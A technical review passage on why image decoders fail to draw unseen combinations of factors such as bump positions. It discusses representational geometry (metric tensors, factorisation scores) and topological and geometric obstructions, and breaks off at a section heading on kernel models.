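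The CoordConv layer adds two fixed channels to the image grid, which hold each pixel's column and row number. A network with one such layer got every position right in both tests. It had about 7,500 adjustable numbers, compared with roughly 200,000 for a good ordinary decoder, and trained in 10 to 20 seconds. It probably works so well because the same small computation runs at every pixel and only has to compare that pixel's coordinates with the requested ones, so a comparison learned in three quadrants works unchanged in the fourth. The gap between CoordConv and ordinary decoders was just as large when the task was to paint a 9 by 9 square around the given point.

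So exact coordinates are enough for some decoders. Liang and colleagues found failures in a common type of decoder, which has to learn from training examples how an abstract code corresponds to a place in the picture. They too were able to fix the failures, by changing how the codes enter the image grid or what the training pictures contain.

The failed drawings also differ between the two studies. The convolutional decoder of Liu and colleagues put most of its probability on the same two pixels for every position requested in the fourth quadrant, rather than blending examples with matching x or y. This may be because its output had a different form, in which the network had to divide a total probability of one among the pixels. Superposition is evidently not the only way a decoder can fail at unseen positions.

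Liang, Fiete and Liu (2024) used an earlier version of the bump task in *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?* They trained a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, to draw bumps on a canvas of 32 by 32 pixels from coordinates given in a positional code. Early in training, the model drew no bump, one bump in the wrong place, or several bumps. Later, its only errors were single misplaced bumps, and eventually these disappeared too.

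In two further runs, Liang, Fiete and Liu cut a hole in the middle of the training positions, covering about 3.5 per cent of them in one run and 10 per cent in the other. Accuracy was only slightly lower inside the larger hole than inside the smaller one, and they suggest that the model might be interpolating exceptionally well or recombining the coordinates. If the larger hole was square, it was about ten pixels across. The bumps had σ = 1, so a blend of training pictures would leave the middle of the hole empty, as in the worked example.

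The 2025 paper cites this diffusion model as producing similar patterns. The comparison is loose because the model drew its multiple bumps early in training and at positions that the training data covered. It is unclear why this model handled a hole in the data and the later decoders didn't. The diffusion model had far denser data, with positions a tenth of a pixel apart, and it drew each picture in many steps. The evidence is also thin, since there were only two such models and the group usually trained each model three times and kept the most accurate run.

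The same diffusion model gave some sign that it did not learn the coordinates independently. When the training positions were up to ten times more finely spaced in x than in y, the model generally placed bumps more accurately in y, whereas one would expect a network that had learned the two separately to be more accurate in x.

### How far a toy task carries

The bump task is a counterexample to the claim that separate codes are sufficient for ordinary decoders to recombine factors. These decoders failed even though their codes were exact, the training pictures had no noise and the training error was low. The pictures are artificial, but the claim is general, so one clear failure refutes it.

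This experiment can't show how common the failure is elsewhere. A decoder with some 300,000 parameters can memorise a few hundred simple pictures, while a commercial image generator has to handle far more combinations than it could store one by one. The two factors are also of the same kind, and a strict rule combines them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks rarely separate into factors so neatly, and they leave open whether transformers and other large models behave the same way.

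*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) reports that several larger generators with continuous training objectives produce unseen combinations of factors, while one that learns to predict discrete symbols does not. But a continuous objective can't be sufficient by itself, because the bump decoders were trained with one, the squared error, and still failed.

*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) is closer to the bump experiment. Its model draws images from a condition, such as a description of the objects, which a separate encoder first turns into a code. Replacing this encoder with a frozen one that gave more disentangled codes raised accuracy on unseen combinations only marginally, and longer training did not help. Like the bump result, this suggests that better separation at the input is not enough. But the new codes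 still did not separate the factors exactly, and an accuracy score does not show whether the wrong images were blends of training examples.

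## How successive layers reshape the representation

The bump decoders receive correct codes, so their errors must arise within the network. Liang and colleagues propose that the layers warp the grid of positions and thereby mix x and y again. If they are right, the warping and mixing should be visible layer by layer, before the network outputs an image.

### A network as a chain of maps

Each layer l applies a function Tₗ to the activity of the layer before it. If the inputs follow a distribution μ₀, the activity at layer l follows

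μₗ = (Tₗ ∘ … ∘ T₁)* μ₀,

where ∘ chains the functions together, starting with T₁. The star stands for the push-forward, which is the distribution that results from drawing inputs at random and passing them through the layers. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a layer squares them. Half of the activity then lands below 0.25, because the layer has squeezed the lower half of the line and stretched the upper half.

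Training should make the distribution at the last layer match the distribution of the training pictures. Liang and colleagues reason that if this distribution differs in shape from the input distribution, for instance because it has a hole in the middle, the layers may have to warp the coordinates to turn one into the other, which easily mixes factors that started out separate.

The push-forward doesn't capture everything that training requires. If the training coordinates have a square hole in the middle, a decoder that swapped x and y would still produce the right distribution of pictures. Its squared error would be large, however, because the loss compares each picture with the correct one for its coordinates. The push-forward also doesn't determine what happens to the held-out codes, which never occur in training.

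### Measuring stretch and mixing

To see what the layers do to the grid, Liang and colleagues use a tool from differential geometry. Let f(x, y) be the activity of one layer, a list of D numbers. Its Jacobian J is a table with D rows and two columns. The first column, ∂f/∂x, gives the change in each unit when x increases slightly, and the second does the same for y. The metric tensor is g = JᵀJ, a two-by-two matrix with the entries

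gxx = Σ (∂fᵢ/∂x)², gyy = Σ (∂fᵢ/∂y)², gxy = Σ (∂fᵢ/∂x)(∂fᵢ/∂y),

where each sum runs over the units of the layer. If the position moves by a small step (dx, dy), the activity moves by a distance whose square is gxx dx² + 2gxy dx dy + gyy dy².

Two quantities follow from this matrix. The volume element, √(gxx gyy − gxy²), is the factor by which the layer enlarges a tiny patch of the grid. If it is 3, the layer has spread the activity from that patch over three times the area, and its density falls to a third. The factorisation score is

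1 − |gxy| / (|gxx| + |gyy|).

It equals 1 when steps in x and y move the activity in perpendicular directions, and it falls as those directions get closer. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) describes this kind of metric as a summary of local correlations in how a layer encodes different task variables, and gxy is the correlation for x and y.

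Liang and colleagues also fit two linear probes at each layer, one to predict x and one to predict y. Each probe is a weighted sum of the layer's units plus a constant, and its R² is 1 if it predicts the coordinate exactly.

The geometric method comes from *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a study of classifiers. Around the turn of the century, Amari and Wu had improved an older kind of classifier by stretching the space near the boundary between two classes, where small differences matter most. Their work led Zavatone-Veth and colleagues to hypothesise that neural networks learn to do this without being designed to. In wide networks with random weights, the volume element had no relation to the task. After training on points separated by a wavy line, it was largest along that line, and the contrast between stretched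 and unstretched areas grew from layer to layer. A 34-layer image classifier with 92 per cent test accuracy showed the same pattern.

The method works in a held-out region because it requires only codes that can be varied smoothly, not correct pictures. This rules out the one-hot code, which has no values between one position and the next. Strictly, the method also requires a smooth network, but the decoders of Liang and colleagues use ReLU units, whose response has a kink at zero. Such a network is linear within many small regions, and its slope changes abruptly between them. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues saw much the same stretching when they mapped the volume element for ReLU classifiers, so the maps are still informative, though they are made of patches.

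### What a perfect decoder would show

For the bump task one can work out what these measures should be at the last layer. The darkness of the pixel in column i and row j is exp(−(i − x)²/4σ²) · exp(−(j − y)²/4σ²), and its derivative with respect to x is that darkness times (i − x)/2σ². Squaring the derivative and summing over the picture gives

gxx = (1/4σ⁴) · Σᵢ (i − x)² exp(−(i − x)²/2σ²) · Σⱼ exp(−(j − y)²/2σ²).

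As long as the bump is at least about a pixel wide and not close to an edge, integrals approximate the sums very well. The first sum is σ³√(2π) and the second is σ√(2π). The σs cancel, which leaves gxx = 2π/4 = π/2. By symmetry, gyy is also π/2. In gxy, each pixel to the right of the centre cancels its mirror image on the left, so the total is zero.

A perfect decoder therefore ends with a volume element of π/2, or about 1.57, and a score of 1 at every position away from the edges. The probe is also perfect, because x equals the sum of each pixel's darkness times its column number, divided by the total darkness, which is the same for every position. The metric follows a general rule that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues credit to Burges. If the similarity of two outputs depends only on the distance between their inputs, the metric is the same everywhere. The bumps meet this condition because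 their overlap depends only on how far apart they are.

The input codes are just as regular. A ramp code is the grid itself, apart from its scale, and a bump code stretches the grid evenly, with x and y in different units. So the input and output of an ideal decoder are both undistorted. The calculation does not require the same of the layers in between, which could warp the grid and straighten it again.

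Edges complicate this slightly. For a bump with σ = 1 centred on a corner pixel, three quarters of the surroundings are outside the picture and the mirror images no longer cancel, so even a perfectly drawn bump scores only about 0.81. This affects only the few pixels nearest the corner, but one of the two held-out regions that Liang and colleagues tried is a corner.

### What happens with depth

Liang and colleagues computed these measures at every layer of decoders with different depths. With both bump and ramp codes, the factorisation and probe scores fell fairly gradually through the network, and x and y were most mixed near the last layer. On maps of the volume element, distortion grew with depth and was worst in the held-out region.

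Shallow networks with ramp codes had a sharper drop in the factorisation score. Liang and colleagues think this is because a ramp code has only two numbers, which the network must expand into 784 pixels, and with fewer layers, each must do more of the expansion. This seems plausible, but the bump code also varies along only two dimensions, though it uses 56 units. The difference is that a bump unit active only near position 8 already resembles a stripe in the picture, whereas the network must compare a ramp unit's activity with many thresholds before any of its own units respond to one place.

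The score fell more smoothly in multilayer perceptrons than in the convolutional decoders, but it fell further. The two kinds of network also appeared to distort the held-out region in opposite ways, one stretching it and the other compressing it. Both fail on the bump task in much the same way, so it is hard to attribute the failure to either stretching or compression in itself.

Liang and colleagues got one architecture to generalise by adding a penalty during training, and its volume element was much smoother with the penalty than without it. The volume element was also fairly even across the held-out region in a decoder that generalised because its training data included stripes. Across these comparisons, distortion in the held-out region was associated with failure to generalise.

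However, some of that association between distortion and error is close to automatic. In the training region, a decoder with low error produces nearly correct images, so the metric of its output must also be nearly correct. In the held-out region, the images are wrong, and wrong images usually have the wrong metric. A map of the distortion at the last layer is therefore largely another plot of the error. Distortion in earlier layers is more interesting because it arises before the decoder has produced an image.

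### Mixing that can be undone

Re-entanglement could mean that a layer has lost information about x and y, or that it still holds both in a form that is hard to use. Liang and colleagues distinguish the two in an appendix, where they count a layer as factorised if some invertible transformation of its activity, however complicated, would separate it into one block of units that depends only on x and another that depends only on y.

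If a layer has two units that hold x and x + y, the second unit mixes the factors, but subtracting the first from it gives y back, so nothing is lost. Normalising flows, a family of generative models, consist entirely of reversible layers, so they can shuffle and mix factors many times and still preserve them.

Other operations can't be reversed:

- Pooling replaces several values with one. If a layer keeps only the larger of two neighbouring values, (2, 6) and (6, 2) both become 6.
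- Clipping removes part of a unit's range. A ReLU unit that computes x − y outputs zero at every position where y is greater than x, so it can't tell (3, 10) from (5, 10).
- Dimension reduction squeezes many units into few. A single unit that holds x + y gives 28 for (8, 20), for (14, 14) and for (20, 8).

Whether a layer loses information depends on all its units together. If one ReLU unit receives x − y and a second receives y − x, subtracting the second's output from the first's recovers x − y at every position. A layer can also pool most of its units without losing information if the remaining units preserve what pooling discards.

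The convolutional decoder of Liang and colleagues has little opportunity to lose information in these ways. It has no pooling, and its four layers enlarge the image from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28. The last layer reduces 64 channels to one, but 784 pixels are more than enough to record two coordinates. Clipping could still discard information, but the failed pictures are evidence against a severe loss. Their bumps tend to line up with the requested x or y, so both coordinates must have survived, at least roughly, to the output.

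By the definition in the appendix, such a decoder may never have entangled its factors. Almost any layer from which x and y can still be recovered counts as factorised, because the definition allows the invertible transformation to recover them. This makes the definition too broad to explain the failure. Drawing a bump depends on whether the next layer, with its existing weights, can use the factors in the form it receives them.

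Mixing the input factors can harm generalisation even when the mixing is reversible. A later layer can undo x + y with one subtraction, and a subtraction learned from the training positions also works in the hole, the region of combinations left out of training. If the mixing bends the grid differently in different places, each place needs a different correction, and the training data contains no examples from which to learn the corrections for the hole.

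### Wrong pictures with perfect scores

The factorisation score can't fall below 0.5. The size of two vectors' dot product is at most the product of their lengths, so |gxy| is at most √(gxx gyy), which is at most half of gxx + gyy. A reported score of 0.75 is therefore halfway from 1 to the minimum, a larger decline than it looks. The score reaches 0.5 only when a step in x and a step in y move the activity along the same line by equal amounts, as in a layer that depends only on x + y.

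The score understates mixing when x and y move the activity by unequal amounts. If both move it along the same line but x moves it ten times as far, gxx is 100, gyy is 1 and gxy is 10 in suitable units. The score is then 1 − 10/101, or about 0.90, even though the two directions are identical. Dividing |gxy| by √(gxx gyy) would have avoided this.

The score is also inconsistent with the appendix's definition of a factorised layer. The layer whose units encode x and x + y scores only 0.67, even though subtracting the first unit from the second recovers y. A layer whose units encode x + y and x − y scores 1, even though both units mix x and y.

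A high score is even weaker evidence that the picture is right. Suppose a decoder adds a picture A(x), which depends only on x, to a picture B(y), which depends only on y. If A is a vertical stripe and B a horizontal one, the result is a cross. When x changes, the stripe A darkens on one side and fades on the other, by equal amounts in every row. When B moves up or down, it changes equally in every column. These changes cancel exactly in gxy, so the cross scores 1 at every position away from the edges.

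The table compares several possible outputs on the 28 by 28 canvas with σ = 1:

| What the decoder draws | gxx | gyy | gxy | Volume element | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bump at (x, y) | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0 | 1.57 | 1 |
| Full cross through (x, y) | 17.5 | 17.5 | 0 | 17.5 | 1 |
| The same cross at about 30 per cent strength | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0 | 1.57 | 1 |
| Bump at (x, 14), whatever y is | 1.57 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
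| Bump with both coordinates at the average of x and y | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.5 |

The full cross stretches the grid about eleven times as much as the bump does, because its stripes run across the whole picture and more pixels change when they move. Fading the cross to about 30 per cent removes even that difference, giving it exactly the same metric as the correct bump, and a linear probe recovers x and y from it perfectly. All three measures therefore fail to detect that the decoder never draws a correct picture.

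The fourth row shows a decoder that has lost all information about y. It scores 1 because a factor with no influence can't be mixed with anything. The loss can be detected from the volume element, which falls to zero, and a probe for y would also fail.

The measured scores don't fit easily with Liang and colleagues' finding that a failed drawing is roughly one picture for x plus one picture for y. In the broken cross from the worked example, the two lines stop before they meet, so they move in different pixels and gxy is close to zero. If the decoder drew only such blends in the held-out region, its last layer should score near 1 there, but the scores were lowest near the last layer. The drop may come from the border of the region, where one bump gives way to several, or from real drawings being messier than the formula. Either way, the falling score and the adding of memorised pictures seem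 to be separate effects.

### The rotated digit

In the rotation experiment, the decoder blended the two images at the edges of the gap instead of rotating the digit. Liang and colleagues plotted each layer's activity with UMAP, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map so that neighbours stay close together. Despite this failure, the maps stayed smooth through the network, with no marked deformation.

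UMAP is imprecise for this purpose because it is designed to preserve which points are neighbours and largely ignores how far apart they are. A layer could therefore stretch the gap considerably without the plot showing it. The metric tensor would be more exact. With a single factor it reduces to one number, gθθ, whose square root is the speed at which the activity moves as the angle changes. A factorisation score can't be computed because there is no second factor.

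Even this speed would reveal little at the output, because inside the gap it is as steady for the wrong answer as for the right one. A correctly rotating digit changes at a nearly constant speed, since turning a picture doesn't alter how much of it there is to move. The wrong answer, a linear blend between the images at 160 and 200 degrees, also changes at a constant speed, but more slowly, because it follows a straight line through pixel space while true rotation follows a curve between the same two images.

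The case rules out a simple version of the warping account, that decoders fail on unseen inputs only because their layers visibly deform the representation. It is weaker evidence about the bump task, because re-entanglement can only occur with at least two factors, which this case lacks.

### Cause or side effect

In their conference presentation, Liang and colleagues say that the layers warp and re-entangle the inputs, "leading to comp gen failure". A plausible mechanism is that a later layer learns from the training positions what a step in x looks like in its input. If the earlier layers bend the grid inside the hole so that a step in x looks like a step in y, or like nothing in training, the later layer will respond wrongly even though its input still contains both coordinates.

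But networks also distort their representations when they work correctly. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) gives the example of a small network that receives a point on a circle and reports which half it is on. After training, the network stretches the space around the two points where the answer changes. It has to do something like this because a tiny change of angle there must flip the output. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found that their image classifiers also stretched the space around incorrect boundaries. The stretching follows whatever function the network has learned, right or wrong, and they leave open whether it helps networks generalise.

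The effect of depth doesn't settle whether a steep fall in the score causes the failure either. If it did, shallow decoders with ramp codes should be among the worst. *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (Pokel and Grewe, 2026) replicated the bump task and found that, for convolutional decoders, the ratio of held-out error to training error rose with depth. The comparison is loose, because the ratio also rises when the error on the training positions falls.

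In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) treat geometry as a warning sign of failure in image classifiers, not necessarily a cause. They compare their measures to cholesterol levels, which doctors used to predict heart disease before anyone understood the biology. They measured the cloud of activity that each class of images forms near the end of a network. Networks whose clouds had fewer effective dimensions tended to do worse when reused for new classes, even when their accuracy on the familiar classes was almost identical. The researchers then examined 20 published architectures, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights were always more accurate on the original task, but the older weights transferred better when they had the richer geometry. The study shows that geometry measured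 on familiar inputs alone can predict failure on unfamiliar ones, which nobody has yet shown for the factorisation score. However, it tested new classes rather than new combinations, and its measures differ from those Liang and colleagues used.

The two successful fixes in the bump task don't isolate the effect of distortion, because each changes both what the decoder learns and how smooth its layers are. For a cleaner test, one could adapt the frozen decoder of Montero and colleagues by training a bump decoder on all positions, freezing its later layers, and retraining the earlier ones with the hole in place. If extra bumps came back, the earlier layers would be the cause, and one could check whether the output was worst where those layers had warped the grid most. If the decoder still drew single bumps, the failure would have to arise in the later layers, however distorted their input was.

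On present evidence, warping describes fairly well where a decoder's learned rules stop applying, but it doesn't explain what the decoder outputs there. A warped grid could equally produce one misplaced bump, a smear or a blank picture, and we can't predict from the metric tensor that the decoder will add a picture for x to a picture for y.

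## Mismatch of shape between the factors and the training outputs

Liang and colleagues suspect that the layers warp the grid because the set of training pictures has a hole where the held-out positions belong, while the full square of coordinates has none. If they were right, part of the failure would come from a mathematical impossibility that longer training could not remove. The hole in the bump task does not create such an impossibility, although topology, the study of the properties of shape that survive stretching and bending, does contain some that directly affect disentangled codes.

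### Sheets, rings and loops

A homeomorphism pairs every point of one set with exactly one point of another and is continuous in both directions, so neighbouring points stay neighbours. Stretching, bending or crumpling a rubber sheet is a homeomorphism. Tearing the sheet is not, because it separates neighbouring points, and neither is gluing two edges together, because it makes neighbours of points that were far apart.

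No homeomorphism turns a whole sheet into a ring, meaning a sheet with a hole in it. You can pull any loop of thread on the whole sheet tight to a single point, but a loop around the hole in the ring gets caught. If a homeomorphism existed, every loop on the ring could also shrink to a point, so there can't be one. This is true whatever the size of the hole. A sheet with a missing corner is still homeomorphic to the whole sheet, because you can stretch the remaining L-shape back into a full square.

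A circle also differs from a line segment because removing a point from the middle of a segment splits it in two, while removing a point from a circle leaves it in one piece.

### Circular factors

Orientation, like hue, is a circular factor, because a 360-degree turn leads back to the start. Suppose an encoder represents orientation by one number, f(θ), which changes continuously with the angle θ. Let h(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°). Half a turn later, h has the same size and the opposite sign, so it must be zero somewhere in between. At that angle, the object and its upside-down version have the same code, so the decoder has to draw the same output for both. If the data are points on a circle of radius 1, the two correct outputs are 2 apart, so the decoder's output is at least 1 away from one of them, however large the network is.

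*Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (Batson, Haaf and colleagues, 2021) reports the effect in small autoencoders. A network was trained on evenly spaced points on a circle to compress each point to one number and then restore it. It restored most points well, but around one angle the restored points were scattered over the whole circle, and the error was about 1,000 times the usual. This break shrank only very slowly with further training. It appeared at a random angle when the training points were evenly spaced, but when one part of the circle had few points, it appeared there. When the network could use two numbers per point, it restored the circle almost perfectly.

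A sphere has the same problem with a code of two numbers. You can stretch a sphere flat if you remove one point, so an autoencoder can get nearly everything right by failing only near that point. In *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders*, Ngairangbam, Rozwoda and colleagues (2025) confirmed that an autoencoder with a two-number code failed near one point, even though its encoder had five hidden layers of up to 1,024 units. A network with one hidden layer of 64 units in both the encoder and the decoder fitted the whole sphere when its code was also a sphere.

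Matching the shape of the code to the data does not remove every discontinuity, however. *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding* (de Haan and Falorsi, 2018) proves that an encoder from images to a circular code must be discontinuous somewhere in the space of all possible images, even if it is a homeomorphism on the images of the object. The pictures of a turning object form a loop in that space, and fading them all to the same grey shrinks the loop to a point. A continuous encoder would have to shrink the loop of codes to a point as well, but that loop runs once around the circle and can't shrink to a point without leaving it.

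The jump does little harm if it is far from any real image. In a common design, the network outputs two numbers, which are then divided by their joint length. This puts the result on a circle and is undefined only where both numbers are zero. The choice of design matters more for rotations in three dimensions. De Haan and Falorsi checked four designs, including the widely used quaternions, and only one passed. In that design, the network outputs two vectors, and a fixed step turns them into a set of perpendicular axes. It was also the only design that had learned a homeomorphic code in earlier experiments.

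Even when a correct code exists, training may not find it. Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them*, trained encoders with circular codes on images of a rotating object and counted two kinds of defect. The winding number is the number of times the code travels around its circle while the object turns once:

ω = (1/2π) ∫ dψ(θ),

where ψ is the angle of the code and the integral covers one full turn of the object. A homeomorphism has a winding number of 1 or −1. Since ω is a whole number, it can't change gradually. If training changed the weights continuously and the two outputs were never both zero, a network that began with ω = 0 would keep it for ever. Real training proceeds in small jumps, and the winding number did sometimes change.

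The crossing number counts how often the path of the two raw outputs crosses itself. In most of the failed encoders, this path was a figure eight that crossed itself near the origin. Dividing the outputs by their length sends half of the angles to an arc at the top of the circle and the other half to an arc at the bottom, with a jump at each end. The decoder can still redraw nearly every image, so training has little error left to reduce. Removing the jumps would require one arc to pass through the other, which would temporarily increase the error.

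The table shows how many of 15 training runs produced a homeomorphic encoder:

| Model | L-shape | Teapot | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, β = 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| VAE, β = 4 | 2 | 15 | 5 |
| GF-VAE, β = 4 | 9 | 13 | 7 |
| VAE also trained on the true angles | 15 | 13 | 0 |

Esmaeili and colleagues propose GF-VAE as a remedy. Its encoder can represent several possible angles for one image and select the most probable, so the code can switch to a distant angle without passing through the bad ones in between. When the L-shape varied in both rotation and colour, which are two circular factors, the ordinary VAE succeeded in one of 15 runs and GF-VAE in seven. The most surprising result is in the bottom row of the table, where even the true angles didn't help with the aeroplane.

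Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, found signs of the same problem in a β-VAE trained on dSprites. The model had high overall disentanglement scores but represented orientation worst of all the factors. They tested pairs of factors with the others held fixed, using a linear model to predict the factor values from the code. The score was 0.996 for the two positions, 0.625 for orientation paired with shape, and 0.506 for orientation paired with size. In the test with size, no unit of the code varied with orientation.

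Gupta and colleagues did not test whether the circular shape caused this. The orientation-and-size test had only 240 images. The symmetry of the shapes in dSprites is a further complication. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after half a turn, so orientation repeats after a different angle for each shape.

Their main experiments therefore use hue, which has no such symmetries. Their method, FactoMap, learns a set of typical images arranged on a lattice whose shape the researchers choose beforehand. When the lattice was an open line, two nearly identical hues on either side of the cut in the colour circle ended up 39 steps apart, the greatest distance possible. On a ring they were one step apart. A β-VAE divided hue between two units, which removed 67 and 58 per cent of the uncertainty about it, and changing either unit produced only part of the colour circle. FactoMap's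 ring coordinate removed 89 per cent, though it had the advantage of a lattice already chosen to match the circular shape of hue.

A circular factor therefore needs at least two units. The code can still be disentangled if those units depend on nothing else, but any metric based on one unit per factor will give it a lower score. Liang and colleagues gave their rotation decoder two numbers for the angle, its cosine and sine, and it still blended images.

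### Why decoders become unstable near a hole

Many image generators draw their codes from a Gaussian distribution, which covers the code space without gaps or holes. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, that this makes the decoder numerically unstable if the data have a hole or consist of separate pieces.

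In the simplest case, the training pictures form two separate groups. A continuous decoder can't jump from one group to the other, so some codes must produce pictures that belong to neither. Such pictures are rare only if the decoder crosses the gap within a narrow band of codes. If the groups are a distance D apart and the band has width ε, the output must change at an average rate of at least D/ε within the band. When the band is narrow, tiny changes in the code therefore produce large changes in the picture. Halving the band's width halves the share of pictures that belong to neither group, but doubles this rate.

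A decoder can fit ring-shaped data in two ways. It can stretch a small patch of codes enormously to cover the hole, or it can bend the sheet of codes into a C and bring the ends together, leaving a thin slit. In the second case, pictures on either side of the slit are almost identical, but their codes lie at opposite ends of the code space. An encoder trained to reverse this decoder must reproduce that separation, so it tears the ring just as it would tear a circle.

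In both cases, the problem arises because the decoder must avoid the hole. It receives codes from everywhere during training or use, and any output in the hole counts as a mistake.

### The hole in the bump task

Liang and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning may apply to their decoder, but they don't prove it. Their source is the set of disentangled input codes, which has no hole, and their target is the set of training pictures, which has a hole.

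The difficulty is that the source has the hole too, because each training picture comes with its own coordinates, and leaving out the central pictures also leaves out the central coordinates. Liang and colleagues assume that the input distribution is factorised, with x and y independent, as they would be on a full square. With an 8 by 8 hole in the middle of the canvas, they aren't independent in the training data, because when x is 14, y never takes a value between 11 and 18. Training therefore requires the decoder to map a ring to a ring, which is topologically possible.

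The correct decoder also has zero loss on these data, because it produces exactly the training pictures at the training positions. The darkness it gives each pixel changes smoothly with x and y over the whole square, and the centre of the bump in each picture gives back the position. The decoder is therefore a homeomorphism from the full square of positions to the full set of bump pictures. Fitting the ring is compatible with filling the hole correctly, and neither requires a discontinuous layer.

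The held-out corner is further evidence against the topological explanation. Without the corner, the training positions form an L-shape, which is homeomorphic to a square, yet the ordinary decoders failed there as well. The one-hot code is also hard to reconcile with this explanation, because decoders using it failed too, although their inputs are isolated points with no hole between them. A finite set of points can act like a continuous shape if it is dense enough. For example, the autoencoders of Batson and colleagues had a break on the circle with 15 or more evenly spaced training points. But a one-hot code makes neighbouring positions no more alike than distant ones, however dense the positions are.

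A hole in the training data is not always enough to make a network fail. Batson and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface with z = x² + y² and height up to 4. They removed everything below a height of 0.2, leaving a round hole in the bottom that covered 5 per cent of the bowl's area as seen from above. The network reconstructed points in the hole better than points beyond the rim. In another experiment, they removed a band around the equator of a sphere, about a tenth of its surface, which left two separate caps. With a code of two numbers, the network usually reconstructed the missing band with low error, apart from the one break that is unavoidable when a sphere is encoded in two numbers.

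Filling these gaps is easier than drawing an unseen bump, because the autoencoder receives the missing point as input and only has to reproduce it, whereas the bump decoder has to turn coordinates into a picture. The surfaces are also only two-dimensional and bend gently. Still, these results show that neither a hole nor a gap between separate pieces makes a network fail.

A hole in the training combinations might still encourage warping. The training loss doesn't penalise a decoder for folding or stretching a part of the grid that has no training examples, and some starting weights may lead to such a warp. But the same is true when a corner of the grid is missing, so this has little to do with topology.

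Topology also gives little guidance about what the decoder will draw in the hole. If the decoder output only a pair of coordinates and were correct all around the edge, continuity would force it to produce every position inside the hole for some input, though perhaps not for the right one. A picture has 784 numbers instead of two, so there are endless ways to fill the hole continuously. The decoder could draw the correct bumps, or it could draw blends of the pictures at the edge. Both join up with the training pictures, so the difference between them is geometric.

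### How sharply the pictures bend

Sets with the same topology can have very different geometry. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with coloured objects of different sizes. Changing the hue alters every pixel of the object, so the effect on the image grows in proportion to the object's width. Changing the size alters only the edge, so the effect grows roughly with the square root of the width. A cylinder with hue around its circumference and size along its length has the right topology, but its circumference is the same for small and large objects. A cone with its tip cut off has the same topology and gets wider as the objects get larger. FactoMap separated the two factors clearly better on the cone than on the cylinder.

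In the bump task, the geometric mismatch is between a grid of positions, where distance can keep growing, and a set of pictures that soon become as different as they can be. Take two bumps whose centres are d pixels apart, with darkness exp(−r²/4σ²) at distance r from the centre. Multiplying the two pictures pixel by pixel and adding up gives 2πσ² · exp(−d²/8σ²), if the bumps are away from the edges and at least about a pixel wide. For a bump with itself, the sum is 2πσ². The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and 0 for pictures with no overlap, is therefore

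exp(−d²/8σ²).

At d = 4σ, the similarity is about 0.14. Many papers use 2σ² instead of 4σ² in the exponent of the bump. This makes the bumps narrower, so the similarity becomes exp(−d²/4σ²), or about 0.018 at d = 4σ.

The table compares two ways of measuring the distance between two such pictures in pixel space, for σ = 1. One is a straight line between them, and the other follows the correct pictures as the bump slides from one position to the other:

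| Shift of the bump | Cosine similarity | Straight line | Through the correct pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.88 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 2 pixels | 0.61 | 2.22 | 2.51 |
| 4 pixels | 0.14 | 3.30 | 5.01 |
| 9 pixels | 0.00004 | 3.54 | 11.28 |

The path through the correct pictures gets 1.25 longer for every pixel the bump moves, but the straight line from the first picture to the current one never gets longer than about 3.54, so the path must keep bending. Once the bump has moved by 2σ, which is two pixels when σ = 1, the picture is changing in a direction perpendicular to the one it started in. A decoder that continued in a straight line from the edge of its training region would soon be far from any correct picture.

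In the 8 by 8 hole, the nearest training positions to the left and right of the middle are at x = 10 and x = 19. The midpoint of the straight line between their pictures is a blend of two half-strength bumps, nine pixels apart. At the requested position, the blend has only about 0.6 per cent of the proper darkness. Its total squared error is 8.4, which is worse than the 6.3 for a blank picture. Blending works only across narrow gaps, because two equal bumps merge into a single peak only if they are less than about 2.8σ apart. If bending is what makes the blends go wrong, making the bumps wider while keeping the hole the same should improve the drawings at unseen positions.

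The same reasoning explains why the hole in the paraboloid was harmless. The paraboloid is 4 wide and 4 deep, and a flat disc laid across the hole would be wrong by at most 0.2, so even a network that only blended the points around the hole would have done well. The paraboloid and the central hole in the bump task have the same topology, and much of the difference in outcome may come from how sharply the missing part curves.

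Bending also explains the failures that topology does not. The images bend as sharply in a corner of the canvas as in the middle, and in a corner the decoder has no training images on the far side to constrain its output. For the rotated digit, the training angles and the training images each form an arc with no hole or closed loop, but the straight line across the 40-degree gap still misses the rotated digits in between.

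The codes with many units have a further mismatch. Under the one-hot code, the inputs for (14, 3) and (14, 25) have a cosine similarity of one half, because they agree in x and differ in y. The bump code gives almost exactly the same value. The decoder has to turn these similar inputs into pictures that have practically nothing in common. It learns to do this for the training positions, but its outputs for new pairs of coordinates are never checked during training.

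This mismatch does not make failure inevitable. The set of correct pictures curves sharply but smoothly, and decoders drew those pictures even in a held-out corner when given either of the fixes that Liang and colleagues found. The geometry explains why a blend of training pictures looks so wrong, but whether a decoder produces a blend depends on how training builds up its outputs.

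## Why trained networks add up what they have seen

A network's answer to an unseen combination depends on which training examples it treats as similar and on what it learned from them. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) works this out for kernel models, whose features stay fixed while training adjusts only their weights. If the input encodes two factors separately, the model's output for an unseen pair of values can only be the sum of two numbers, one for each value, and the bump decoders do something very similar.

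### From similarity to addition

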